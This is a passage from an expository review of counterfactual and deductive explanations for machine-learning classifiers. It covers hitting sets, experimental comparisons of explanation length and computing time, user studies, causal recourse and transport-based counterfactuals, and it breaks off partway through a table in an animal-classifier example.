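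Before the 2026 paper, Asher and colleagues had already pointed out that one can delete entries from the complete description of the changed case until only those needed for the new prediction remain. Ignatiev and colleagues add the proof that the changed features are not deleted, so the result can still serve as a counterfactual.

They also write out Lewis's version directly, by listing all the nearest cases that get a different class. For the applicant, this gives "with a high income, or as a man, you would have got the loan". The sentence shows that sex matters, but it omits her record, because the method drops the values that the nearest cases share with her data. The method also omits any alternative that needs more changes than the nearest cases. The number of nearest cases can grow exponentially with the number of features.

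### From all the counterfactuals to a proof of the refusal

The support completes a proof that the applicant would have got the loan. She also asked why the bank refused her. The proof of the refusal, {H, M}, contains neither her clean record nor a high income. One can also recover this proof from counterfactuals, but only by using all of them together.

Minimal hitting sets link a prediction's deductive explanations to its contrastive sets. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave it sharing none with at least one of them. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the deductive explanations of a prediction are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive sets, and vice versa.

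| Applicant | Contrastive sets | Minimal hitting sets (proofs of refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, clean record | {H}, {M} | {H, M} |
| Low income, fraud conviction | {H, F}, {M, F} | {F}, {H, M} |

For the applicant with a clean record, hitting both {H} and {M} requires both features. For the woman with a conviction, F hits both sets by itself, and H and M together also hit both, since each hits one. These are the two proofs that the deletion algorithm found for her.

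If the fixed features include none from some contrastive set, changing the features in that set can still reverse the decision, so every proof must include at least one feature from each contrastive set. Conversely, fixing at least one feature from each set rules out a reversal, because any reversal has to change every feature in some contrastive set.

The theorem comes from the computer scientist Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. The applicant's form, the bank's rule and the claim that the bank approved her contradict one another. A deductive explanation is a smallest set of entries on the form that keeps the contradiction, and a contrastive set is a smallest set we can delete to remove it. An engineer faces the same kind of problem when looking for the components whose failure would account for a broken device's behaviour.

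A single counterfactual isn't enough to recover the proof. If the applicant hears only that a high income would have got her the loan, she knows the contrastive set {H}, whose only minimal hitting set is {H}. She would conclude that a low income guarantees refusal, which is false for men with clean records. She can correctly infer that every proof of her refusal includes her income, because a proof can't omit a feature that could reverse the decision by itself. But the counterfactual doesn't tell her that her sex also matters. Adding the support doesn't help, because a clean record is a condition for the approval and plays no part in the refusal.

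Someone who can query the model with a solver can discover that the list is incomplete. When the solver checks whether a low income guarantees refusal, it returns a counterexample, such as a low-income man with a clean record and a car. He differs from the applicant only in sex, so {M} is added to the list. The new hitting set is {H, M}, and this time the solver finds no counterexample. Ignatiev and colleagues say their theorem allowed them to design the first algorithm that lists all the deductive explanations of a prediction.

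If the bank wants only one proof of the refusal, it doesn't need to collect counterfactuals, because the deletion algorithm finds {H, M} in four tests. Recovering the proof from counterfactuals matters more to an applicant or consumer group that can't access the model and must rely on what the bank discloses. They need every contrastive set, and the number of these sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. If the bank withholds even one, the hitting sets of the others may be too small to guarantee the refusal, and the missing feature may be the one the bank wanted to hide.

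## Are counterfactuals still simpler once the conditions are counted?

For the toy bank's applicant, the counterfactual is no longer shorter than the proof of her refusal once the bank adds the missing condition. "With a high income" mentions one feature, but "with a high income and no fraud conviction" mentions two, as does the proof. A bank with four features is weak evidence about real classifiers, though. An explanation can also be simpler in ways other than length, because it takes less computation to produce or because people find it easier to use.

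### Length

There is good evidence that counterfactuals are short. In 2020, Ignatiev and colleagues computed every deductive explanation and every contrastive set for the predictions of boosted trees on six datasets. Depending on the dataset, deductive explanations averaged about 2 to 7.5 features, and contrastive sets about 1.5 to 3.5. Many contrastive sets contained a single feature. They inferred that users may prefer contrastive explanations, because smaller explanations are easier to interpret.

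In the same experiment, predictions tended to have more contrastive sets than deductive explanations. On German credit data, the average prediction had 59 deductive explanations and 67 contrastive sets. Each counterfactual was short, but the lender could have given many others.

These counts leave out the conditions that a counterfactual depends on. In 2026, Ignatiev and colleagues also counted these conditions, called the support. They used 21 public tabular datasets and explained up to 200 predictions from each, 3,755 in all. For each dataset, they trained boosted trees with 50 trees per class and a neural network with 24 ReLU units. The table gives the average number of features, with the median in brackets.

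| | Boosted trees | Small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Changed features | 1.97 (1) | 2.06 (1) |
| Support | 8.24 (7) | 20.58 (17) |
| Completed counterfactual (both together) | 10.21 (8) | 22.64 (19) |
| Deductive explanation of the original prediction | 9.04 (8) | 19.73 (15) |

On average, the completed counterfactual is slightly longer than the deductive explanation. The support makes up four-fifths of the completed counterfactual on trees and nine-tenths on networks, so counterfactuals are usually short mostly because they omit the support.

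Deductive explanations and completed counterfactuals prove different outcomes, so comparing their lengths is only a rough test. The comparison also puts counterfactuals at a slight disadvantage, because a witness that has only just crossed the boundary between the classes may need a longer support. On the networks, 35% of the witnesses were about as close to that boundary as the solver allowed. When Ignatiev and colleagues moved the witnesses further from it, the completed counterfactuals shrank from 22.64 features to 21.38, which is still longer than the average deductive explanation.

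The averages combine datasets with very different results. The threeOf9 dataset has nine features, and the trees use three of them. Every counterfactual there changed one feature and needed no support. On the sonar dataset, which has 60 features, the average counterfactual for the network changed two features and depended on about 55 others.

A defender of counterfactuals can point out that "everything else staying the same" takes five words however many features it covers. Those words are enough for someone who only wants to check the claim against the model, but someone who wants to act on the explanation needs to know which of those features matter.

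For trees, writing out the support would help her a good deal. On average, 58% of the features were free to take any value. Some of these were never used by the model, but 49% of the features it did use were also free. For the networks, only 17% were free, and in 22% of cases the support contained every unchanged feature. In those cases the completed counterfactual covered only the witness, so it was no more informative than the five words. Moving the witnesses away from the line raised the share of free features to 22% and reduced the share of cases with every unchanged feature in the support to 12%.

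These experiments don't establish how short a completed counterfactual could be, because the supports and deductive explanations in the table are subset-minimal but not necessarily the shortest possible. The networks are also tiny, with 273 to 1,121 trained parameters, and all the data is tabular, so the results don't show how many conditions a counterfactual about a large language model or an image classifier would need.

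### Computing time

A counterfactual without its conditions also takes less time to compute than a proof. Ignatiev and colleagues ran everything on a laptop with a limit of five minutes per explanation. The table gives times in seconds.

| Task | Trees, mean | Trees, median | Networks, mean | Networks, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the changes only | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Find a deductive explanation | 1.53 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
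| Find the changes and the support | 2.10 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| List all the closest cases with a different class | over 51.87 | 2.17 | not run | not run |

(The trees and the networks used different solvers, and the times for trees are processor time while those for networks are elapsed time, so they should not be compared with each other.)

On trees, finding the changes took about half as long as finding a deductive explanation, and on networks it took about a quarter as long. With the support included, the counterfactual took longer than the deductive explanation. The difference hardly matters at this scale, because all these runs finished within the time limit and the slowest completed counterfactual for a network took 28 seconds.

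Lewis's version of a counterfactual, which considers all the closest cases, took far longer to compute. The program that listed them hit the five-minute limit for 428 of the 3,755 predictions. The mean in the table counts each of these as five minutes, so the true mean is higher. Where the program finished, it found a median of 19 closest cases per prediction and a maximum of 17,697. A sentence with 19 alternatives is hard to follow, and nobody could use one with thousands.

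Most counterfactual software returns one changed data point without proving anything about other points. Ignatiev and colleagues compared their method with three such programs on the same predictions. DiCE, the program from the cherry-picking experiments, makes random changes to the instance and then trims them to keep them few. Growing Spheres samples points in widening rings around the instance until it finds one with a different class. The third program implements Wachter and colleagues' optimisation.

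| Method | Features changed, trees | Features changed, networks | Mean seconds, trees | Mean seconds, networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues (with support) | 1.97 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 0.31 |
| DiCE | 2.31 | 2.08 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 3.51 | 9.84 | 5.52 | 27.55 |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 20.59 | 20.12 | 41.13 | 4.16 |

So a guarantee doesn't usually require the person to change more features. DiCE is the only other method that comes close on this measure, and on trees it is also about four times as fast. In 13% of cases on trees and 20% on networks, DiCE changed fewer features than the method with the guarantee, which looks for a subset-minimal set of changes rather than the smallest one. On the promoters dataset, which has 58 features, DiCE changed an average of 4.2 features of the network's input, compared with 6.1 for the method with the guarantee.

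Wachter and colleagues' method did poorly on the number of features changed, but it minimises the total size of the changes, not their number. They had expected their distance to favour changes to a few features, but the implementation in this test changed about 20. It rescaled every feature to the same range and started from a random row of data that already had the desired class. It also failed to return a valid counterfactual for 8% of the predictions on trees and 11% on networks.

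A bank that already uses one of these programs could keep it and compute a proof for each data point it returns. Ignatiev and colleagues also tried this. With DiCE on trees, the proof left out at least one of the changed features in 23% of cases, which means the counterfactual included a change that made no difference to the outcome. With Wachter and colleagues' method on trees, this happened in 99% of cases. Writing out the conditions can therefore remove items from a counterfactual as well as add them.

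### Ease of use

Experiments only partly support the 2020 paper's inference that shorter explanations are easier for people to interpret. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), people used sets of if-then rules of varying complexity. Almost every increase in complexity slowed them down, but extra lines and newly defined concepts slowed them much more than repeated terms did.

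A follow-up, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), also measured accuracy and satisfaction. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, report that its participants took longer over more complex rules and found them harder, but that complexity had little effect on accuracy. This may not hold for rules longer than those tested. The follow-up also found that people were slower and less accurate at counterfactual questions, which asked whether a changed input would alter the system's recommendation, than at working out the recommendation itself.

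Warren and colleagues ran their own comparison with 127 people and a simulated app that predicts whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app uses units of alcohol, body weight, drinking time, gender and whether the stomach is full. Participants guessed the app's output for 40 people and received feedback after each guess. One group also got counterfactuals (John would have been under the limit on three units instead of four), another got causal explanations (John is over the limit because he drank four units), and a control group saw only the app's output. All three groups then guessed the output for 40 new cases without help.

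Over both rounds, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. The counterfactual and causal groups differed much more in satisfaction and trust than in accuracy. The counterfactual group was more satisfied (d = 0.76) and trusted the app more (d = 0.88), where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one. But the counterfactual group was not significantly more satisfied or trusting than the control group, which received no explanations.

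Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found a similar gap between how helpful people find explanations and how well they predict decisions. They used the drinking app and an equivalent app about chemical safety, a subject participants knew little about. In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted 16 new decisions. Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful than causal explanations, and the type of explanation accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. It had no detectable effect on the accuracy of their predictions, which was 66% for the drinking app and 56% for the chemical app, compared with 50% for guessing.

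In a second experiment, 173 other people decided for themselves whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time counterfactuals did improve accuracy, meaning agreement with the app, but the effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation. Counterfactuals helped more when the right answer was that driving or handling the chemical was allowed, but when it was not allowed, people who had read causal explanations did better. This is a concern for giving counterfactuals to refused loan applicants, since a refusal is also the bad outcome. However, the result comes from breaking down one experiment after the fact, so it needs repeating.

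Neither team tested a deductive explanation in the strict sense. "John is over the limit because he drank four units" doesn't guarantee that everyone who drank four units is over the limit, since a heavier person might be under it. Like the counterfactual, it names one feature and leaves the other conditions unstated. These experiments therefore compare "if" with "because" in sentences of equal length. They can't show whether people do better with a counterfactual that changes two features than with a proof that lists nine or twenty.

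Experiments with rules come closer to that comparison. In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues compared rules with examples in a simulated app for choosing insulin doses. According to Warren and colleagues, the rules helped people identify the decisive feature and feel they understood the system better. Neither rules nor examples made people better at predicting what the system would do, and both groups tended to follow its advice even when it was wrong. The rules were contrastive, however, so this was not a clean test of proofs against counterfactuals either. In an older experiment by Lim and colleagues (2009), which Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) describe in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people understood a decision tree best with answers to "why?", and less well with answers to "why not?" or "what if?"

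Which kind of explanation people prefer depends on the situation. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) asked 17 people about explanations for the behaviour of smart homes. Participants preferred causal explanations for their simple wording and when time was short, and counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. The study was small and measured only preferences, but it undermines the idea that counterfactuals are always simpler to read.

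A counterfactual can also state a range of values instead of a single one. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with the help of a model. Some got no explanation, some got feature importance scores, and the rest got counterfactuals with either single values or ranges. When people could see the model's prediction, those given ranges estimated prices significantly better than those given no explanation. For those given single values, the improvement was not quite significant (p = 0.079).

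Röber and colleagues call ranges superior, but they found no statistically significant differences between the types of explanation. No type of explanation helped people predict the model's output for new houses. People who had seen ranges let the model decide more often than people without explanations, as long as they could see all the facts about the house. Relying on the model more without predicting it better is not clearly an improvement, even though the model usually made smaller errors than the participants here.

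### Reading too much into a counterfactual

None of this shows whether people notice what a counterfactual leaves out. Xuan and colleagues tested a closely related question with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants read explanations of a model that predicts the risk of disease from seven measurements. In one counterfactual, a person at high risk would have been predicted to be at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 29. Participants then judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation was enough to determine whether one statement was true or false, but the other went beyond it, for example by claiming that glucose and body mass index were the most influential factors.

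For counterfactuals, only 53% judged the first kind of statement correctly, and 39% recognised that the second kind could not be inferred. Guessing among the three answers would be correct 33% of the time. People were even worse at spotting the limits of the other explanations, which were a chart of feature importance, a map of how two features affect the prediction, and the model itself, shown as a tree or an equation.

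Participants rated the counterfactual as easier to understand than the full model, by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. Yet they judged the first kind of statement correctly almost as often with the model (50%) as with the counterfactual (53%). The comparison is rough because the statements were different for each explanation, but it suggests that a short sentence can seem much easier to understand than it is.

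One remedy is to add a second explanation that corrects the likely misreading of the first. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes a framework for choosing such pairs. An experiment on alterfactuals, which show how far an input can change without affecting the prediction, provides some evidence that this remedy could work. An alterfactual for an image is roughly equivalent to the list of free features for a loan application. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) reports that people who saw alterfactuals predicted an image classifier's output better than people who saw no explanation (d = 0.79). People who saw alterfactuals, alone or with counterfactuals, also did better than people who saw only counterfactuals, with effects between 0.5 and 0.7. However, people who saw alterfactuals were no better at identifying which features the classifier relied on.

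Xuan and colleagues' participants overestimated how much they could learn about importance from a counterfactual. The applicant might instead make the mistake of relying on the counterfactual after one of its conditions has failed. None of these experiments tested for that mistake directly. It may have contributed to the errors with the drinking app, where participants learned that three units would have been fine for John and then had to judge people of other weights, but the published scores don't separate this mistake from guessing. A direct test would be easy to run. Half the participants would read "with a high income, you would have got the loan", and the other half would read "with a high income and no fraud conviction, you would have got the loan". Both groups would then predict the bank's decision on a high earner with a fraud conviction.

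## Which features should be held fixed?

Every counterfactual so far has changed one or two entries on an application form and left the others alone. In life, though, one change often brings others. Somebody who gets a raise usually saves more, and somebody who moves to a better-paid job has their length of employment reset to zero. When features depend on one another like this, people disagree about what "everything else staying the same" should mean.

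### A raise that also increases savings

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, illustrate the problem with a bank that approves a loan if

$$\text{salary} + 5 \times \text{balance} \ \geq\ \$225{,}000$$

"Recourse" means getting a bad decision reversed by changing one's own situation. An applicant earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank, so her score is $200,000. If her balance stays fixed, her salary has to rise by the whole $25,000 shortfall, to $100,000.

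But suppose people like her save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 30 cents to the balance and 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars to the score, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

| Salary | What happens to the balance | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $75,000 | (actual case) | $25,000 | $200,000 | Refuse |
| $85,000 | Stays fixed | $25,000 | $210,000 | Refuse |
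| $85,000 | Rises with salary | $28,000 | $225,000 | Approve |
| $100,000 | Stays fixed | $25,000 | $225,000 | Approve |
| $100,000 | Rises with salary | $32,500 | $262,500 | Approve |

Both figures are correct. If a clerk changes only the salary on the applicant's form, it must be at least $100,000 for the classifier to approve the loan. But if the applicant actually gets a salary of $85,000 and keeps saving as before, her next application will succeed. A bank that advises her to earn $100,000 is asking for $15,000 more than she needs, and she may give up on a loan she could get.

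Calculating the second figure requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how each feature depends on the others. The calculation has three steps. The first finds the part of this applicant's balance that the equations don't account for. 30% of her salary is $22,500, so the remaining $2,500 of her balance comes from elsewhere. The second step sets her salary to $85,000. The third recomputes everything that depends on salary, giving a balance of $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000.

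Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on an ordinary counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if nothing else depends on the features that the person changes. Otherwise the advice may be too demanding, as it is here, or it may fail. In their other example, a farming team is choosing where to plant rice to get a better harvest. A counterfactual might recommend higher ground. But if the temperature drops by 1°C for every 100 metres of altitude, the move may leave the predicted harvest unchanged.

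They also tried their method on German credit data. The classifier rated a 32-year-old man as a risky customer when he asked for $1,938 over 24 months. In the nearest counterfactual he was 38, so he would have to wait six years. With the causal model, he could apply a year later for $800 less, and the repayment period would shorten to 22 months as a consequence. For 50 people with bad outcomes, acting on ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than following the method's recommendations with one type of classifier, and 65% more with another. Some advantage was to be expected, since they prove that their method never recommends an action that takes more effort if the causal model is right. Here the causal model was a simple graph with equations fitted by linear regression, so the percentages show how much effort people would avoid if that graph is correct.

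Causal equations can also leave out things that matter to the applicant, such as time. If she really saves 30% of her $75,000 salary in the account, her balance grows by $22,500 a year. In about three months it would reach $30,000, enough for approval on her present salary.

### Features are not actions

Barocas and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations name features, which people can change only through actions. Someone who wants a higher income can look for another job, ask for a raise or work more hours. Suppose a bank considers income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs may reach the income named in the explanation and not get the loan, because her length of employment has dropped. If she stays and waits for a raise, both features improve, and she needs less income than the explanation specified. A single equation linking income to length of employment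 would not correct the explanation, because the link depends on how she raises her income.

The most useful feature to name may also depend on her plans. Suppose either $5,000 more income or six more months in her job would be enough. If a raise would take six months of gruelling work, she may as well wait. If she needs the money now and can find better-paid work at once, the bank should tell her about income.

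The bank cannot settle such questions by measuring which change is smallest, because someone has to choose how to scale each feature. Barocas and colleagues criticise methods that scale features using only their variation in the training data. How much people differ on a feature is a poor guide to how hard it would be for one of them to change it. In the salary example, Karimi and colleagues' method measures each change as a share of the feature's range, so $5,000 of extra savings counts as about twice as much effort as $10,000 of extra salary, whereas in dollars it would count as half as much.

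Barocas and colleagues list other unstated assumptions behind explanations of this kind. One is that the decision can be treated in isolation from the rest of a person's life. Another is that the model will not change before the applicant applies again. A third is that the model is monotonic, meaning that an increase in a favourable feature, such as income, never hurts an applicant. People naturally read "if your income had been £45,000" as "£45,000 or more", but that reading is safe only if the model is monotonic.

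US credit law relies on a different kind of explanation, which doesn't alter the application. Lenders must give refused applicants the "principal reasons", in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests picking the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below an average, either of all applicants or of those who only just passed. Because this compares the applicant with other people, lenders don't have to decide which features to hold fixed. But the reasons can be vague, since a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short, or by how much.

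### Shielding a feature without fixing it

The advice to earn $85,000 also depends on an unstated condition, that the applicant keeps her savings. If she hears only about her salary, she may conclude that her savings don't matter and spend some of them, and then the bank will refuse her again.

Sander Beckers discusses a version of this example in *Causal Explanations and XAI* and distinguishes several ways to read a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues hold every other variable at its actual value. Researchers who study causation usually let all the other variables respond to the change. One can also hold some variables fixed and let the rest respond, provided the explanation includes a list of the fixed ones. Beckers prefers this last reading and adds a second list, of variables that must be shielded from interference.

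Shielding a variable is different from holding it fixed. To keep her balance at $25,000 while her salary rises, the applicant would have to spend the extra $3,000, which is itself an interference. A shielded balance can rise to $28,000. Beckers treats the $2,500 that doesn't come from her salary as an initial deposit. The full explanation is then that, given an initial deposit of $2,500, a salary of $85,000 would have got her the loan, as long as nothing disturbs the way her savings depend on her salary.

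This list looks like a counterfactual's support, the unchanged features it depends on, but it contains a different kind of condition.

| | Support | Beckers's lists |
|---|---|---|
| What one must know | The classifier | The classifier and a causal model of the applicant's life |
| Salary needed | $100,000 | $85,000 |
| Condition | The balance is still $25,000 | The deposit is still $2,500 and savings follow salary |
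| How she could break it | By letting her balance fall | By spending what she would have saved |

The support cannot express the easier advice, which is to change both features, to a salary of $85,000 and a balance of $28,000. Ignatiev and colleagues require a minimal set of changes, and this pair is not minimal because a large enough change in either feature would be sufficient by itself. Beckers's list is more useful as advice because it identifies the processes in her life that must continue, while the support identifies the entries that must stay the same on her next form.

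It is also much harder to produce. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of a causal model without randomness and acknowledges that such models are hard to obtain. A bank has its own classifier, but it can only estimate how a raise would affect its customers' savings. The difficulty disappears if no feature depends on another, and Beckers proves that all the readings agree in that case.

In the loan example, the choice of reading changes how large a raise the applicant needs. It can also affect whether the outcome changes at all. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe an image with two linked pixels. Turning the first one on switches the second one off, even if the second has power. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. Suppose both have power, so the first is on and the second is off. If the first pixel had been off and the second is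 held fixed, the label would have been different. But if the second pixel is allowed to change, it would have come on and the image would still have been labeled "active".

The example has the same structure as a philosophers' puzzle in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle a moment before Billy's would have done. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, although it would have shattered anyway. Halpern's definition also counts her throw as a cause, because it allows us to hold chosen variables at their actual values, such as the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle. So under the causal approach, we sometimes have to hold variables fixed to find out what produced an outcome, but someone who wants to change the outcome has to allow for how those variables would respond. Chockler and Halpern know of no current method for explaining image classifiers that takes such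 links between pixels into account.

### People who do not exist

Holding everything else fixed can also produce an unrealistic person. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a man who imagines being a woman and changes nothing else: "if I were a woman I would be 190cm tall and weigh 85 kg". The altered data point is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the cases that usually occur. The training data contains few such people, so it gives little reason to trust the model's output for them. De Lara and colleagues call such counterfactuals false. They probably are false as claims about how a person's life would have gone, but a claim about what the classifier would output for that data point can still be true.

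Wachter and colleagues had noticed this difficulty and suggested changing career along with income to keep the imagined case realistic. If a causal model were available, it would make such adjustments systematically. De Lara and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only data. It uses optimal transport to pair members of one group with members of another. Optimal transport originally concerned how to move a pile of sand into a new shape with the least effort.

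With a single numerical feature, such as height, the pairing preserves rank:

$$T(x) = F_1^{-1}\big(F_0(x)\big)$$

Here F₀(x) is the share of men who are no taller than x, and F₁⁻¹ converts that share into a height using the women's distribution. A man taller than 90% of men becomes a woman taller than 90% of women. With several features, optimal transport chooses the pairing that moves people the shortest total distance, usually measured by squared differences. The counterfactual then adjusts the other features as the data suggest (mutatis mutandis, "with the necessary changes made") instead of holding all else equal.

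De Lara and colleagues prove that, when differences are squared, this pairing produces the same counterfactuals as certain causal models, including the common kind with linear, additive effects. Outside those cases, the paired woman is only a statistical counterpart, and we can't tell from the data whether this particular man would have had her height and weight.

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2024) combines transport with a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which. The method adjusts the features one at a time, in causal order. On each feature, the person keeps the same rank among people who have the same values on the features that influence it. In a simulated example, a person in group 0 has a score of 18.24%. The table shows how the score changes when that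 person moves to group 1.

| Step | Change in score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Change the group and nothing else | −10.66 |
| Adjust the first feature | +15.63 |
| Adjust the second feature, given the first | +38.18 |
| Total | +43.15 |

Belonging to group 1 would have hurt this person if all else had stayed equal, but helped a great deal if all else had been adjusted. These figures are based on the assumption that the first feature influences the second. If the influence runs the other way, the total is 38.09 points, so the size of the effect depends on the causal graph, which we have to assume.

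Fernandes Machado and colleagues used real data to test two models that predict whether a law student's first-year grades will be above the median. One model uses race, earlier grades and the entrance exam score, like the network that Wachter and colleagues explained. The other leaves out race, so changing only a student's race cannot affect its prediction, and it looks neutral by the ordinary test. But when the researchers replaced Black students' earlier grades and exam scores with those of their white counterparts, this model's predicted chance of above-median grades rose by an average of 18 percentage points. For the model that uses race, it rose by 37. Two other methods, one of which needs no causal graph, gave nearly the same results.

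The adjusted comparison is not necessarily fairer. Suppose that hospitals operate on Black mothers less often during childbirth only because their babies tend to be smaller. Fernandes Machado and colleagues do not consider this difference discriminatory in itself. Yet a comparison would find an effect of race if it adjusted the baby's weight, but not if it held the weight fixed. Whoever makes the comparison must first judge which differences between groups may legitimately influence the decision, and the data and the causal graph are not enough to determine that.

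### Proofs about impossible applicants

A defender of counterfactuals can reply that deductive explanations also have a questionable background assumption. They must hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations that no person could have. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from simplified census records. A model predicts that a man earns at least $50,000, and the deductive explanation lists his education, his occupation, that he is married and that he is a husband. Being married is on the list only to rule out unmarried husbands. If we tell the solver that all husbands are married, it can leave his being married out of the explanation.

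The counterfactuals for the same man have a worse problem than the longer proof, which was only wordy. One of them changes only his marital status, so its witness is an unmarried husband, which is impossible. The reply therefore only partly succeeds, because a guarantee that covers impossible cases still covers all the possible ones, while a counterfactual may depend entirely on an impossible case.

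We can see both effects in the toy bank, which approves anyone without a fraud conviction who has a high income or is male. Suppose everybody with a high income (H) owns a car (O), and consider a woman with a low income, no fraud conviction and no car.

| | All combinations allowed | High earners without cars excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal changes that reverse the refusal | {H}, {M} | {H, O}, {M} |
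| Proofs of the refusal | {H, M} | {H, M}, {M, O} |

Excluding impossible cases makes a reversal harder to find, because the example that shows it must now be a possible person. "With a high income" has to become "with a high income and a car", even though the bank ignores cars. The exclusion also makes a guarantee easier to give, because there are fewer cases to cover. The existing proof still works, and "no car and not male" now guarantees refusal too, since a woman without a car must have a low income.

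The new proof is logically correct but misleading. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, call such explanations superfluous and show that there can be very many of them. In one of their examples, the classifier uses only the last of n yes-or-no features, and a constraint makes that feature "yes" exactly when at least n/2 of the other features are "yes". With 20 features, an instance with "yes" for every feature has 92,378 explanations that each consist of ten irrelevant features, and one that consists of the feature the classifier uses.

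Earlier work had only excluded the impossible cases. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) does this by explaining the statement "if this case is possible, the classifier gives it this class", which is automatically true of impossible cases. The resulting explanations are never longer than necessary, but some are still superfluous. Cooper and Amgoud therefore compare explanations by coverage, the set of possible cases that an explanation applies to, and discard an explanation if another one covers all the same cases and more. In the toy bank, "no car and not male" covers two possible applicants. "Low income and not male" covers those two and two others, so the explanation about the car is discarded.

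However, a feature can cover many customers without being causally relevant. In Beckers's version of the loan example, everybody with more than $1,000,000 in savings rents a safety deposit box. Among possible customers, "has a safety deposit box" guarantees approval and covers more people than "has exactly $1,200,000 in savings". For a customer with both, the rule would therefore keep the box and discard the savings, even though renting a box would not help anyone else's application.

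The rule also makes explanations harder to compute, because checking the coverage condition is one level higher in computational complexity than checking whether a set of facts guarantees a class. Cooper and Amgoud offer a faster alternative that tests explanations only against a sample of cases, but those explanations aren't guaranteed to hold outside the sample. For example, a sample might support the explanations that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young on milk and that an eagle is not a mammal because it lays eggs. If the sample leaves out the platypus, which does both, it won't reveal that the two explanations contradict each other.

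Somebody must therefore decide which cases a proof should cover. Halpern's definition makes this choice explicit by defining every explanation relative to a stated set of situations. Chockler and Halpern show why the choice matters, using a classifier that detects brain tumours in scans. Tumours are so rare in the general population that nearly all scans sharing the value of almost any single pixel get the answer "no tumor", so that pixel could pass as a good explanation of the answer. They recommend considering only patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour. An explanation then has to include pixels from all the most likely tumour sites.

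A proof that relies on such a restriction holds only as long as the restriction does. If a woman with a high income and no car applies to the toy bank, she gets the loan, and "no car and not male" no longer guarantees refusal. The risk is greater when the constraints come from data. Yu and colleagues automatically extract if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data, but a new applicant may be an exception. Their software therefore reports which rules each explanation used, so that a person can check them. Like the support of a counterfactual, this list shows what the explanation depends on.

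## What goes wrong when counterfactuals are used to verify or interpret a model

An applicant needs an explanation to be right only about the decision in her own case, but developers and regulators use explanations of single decisions to find out how a model treats people in general, or to check that it never does something it shouldn't. A counterfactual that is true of one decision can still mislead them about how the model behaves in other cases.

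### Mistaking one case for a rule

Suppose a regulator reads a stack of letters from the toy bank, all addressed to low-income women with clean records. Every letter says the applicant would have got the loan if she had a high income, so the regulator concludes that high income brings approval. That rule holds in only four of the eight possible high-income cases, because it leaves out the condition "and no fraud conviction". None of the letters mention fraud, so reading more of them wouldn't reveal the missing condition.

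With more features, the rule can be much further off. The bank that approves high earners who have none of 58 disqualifying marks accepts only one of about 288 million billion possible combinations of marks, so "high income brings approval" is false for nearly all of them. Yet the rule might be right for 95% of the bank's real high earners, if few of them have any marks. Much of the argument about popular explanation software is about whether to judge a rule by real customers or by all possible combinations.

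### One reason for opposite decisions

LIME, SHAP and Anchor are three widely used explanation programs. LIME makes random variations on the instance, runs the classifier on them and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. SHAP divides the credit for a prediction among the features, using a method from game theory called Shapley values. Anchor looks for a short if-then rule that nearly always leads to the same class. All three can work by running the model without knowing what is inside it, so they suit models too large for a solver.

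Asher and colleagues argued in 2022 that these programs in effect give counterfactual explanations but omit the ceteris paribus conditions. The user sees a short list of features and assumes they are sufficient for the decision. But the listed features lead to the decision only in combination with other values that the program doesn't report. Two cases can therefore share the listed values and get opposite decisions, which couldn't happen if those values were sufficient.

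Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, give an example of a model that sorts animals into seven classes. The model has one tree per class, each with a single test, and predicts the class with the highest score.

| Class | Question | Pit viper's score | Toad's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | Does it have a tail? | −0.055 | **0.008** |
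| Bird | Does it have feathers? | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Bug | Does it have six legs? | −0.055 | −0.055 |
| Fish | Does it have fins? | −0.055 | −0.055 |
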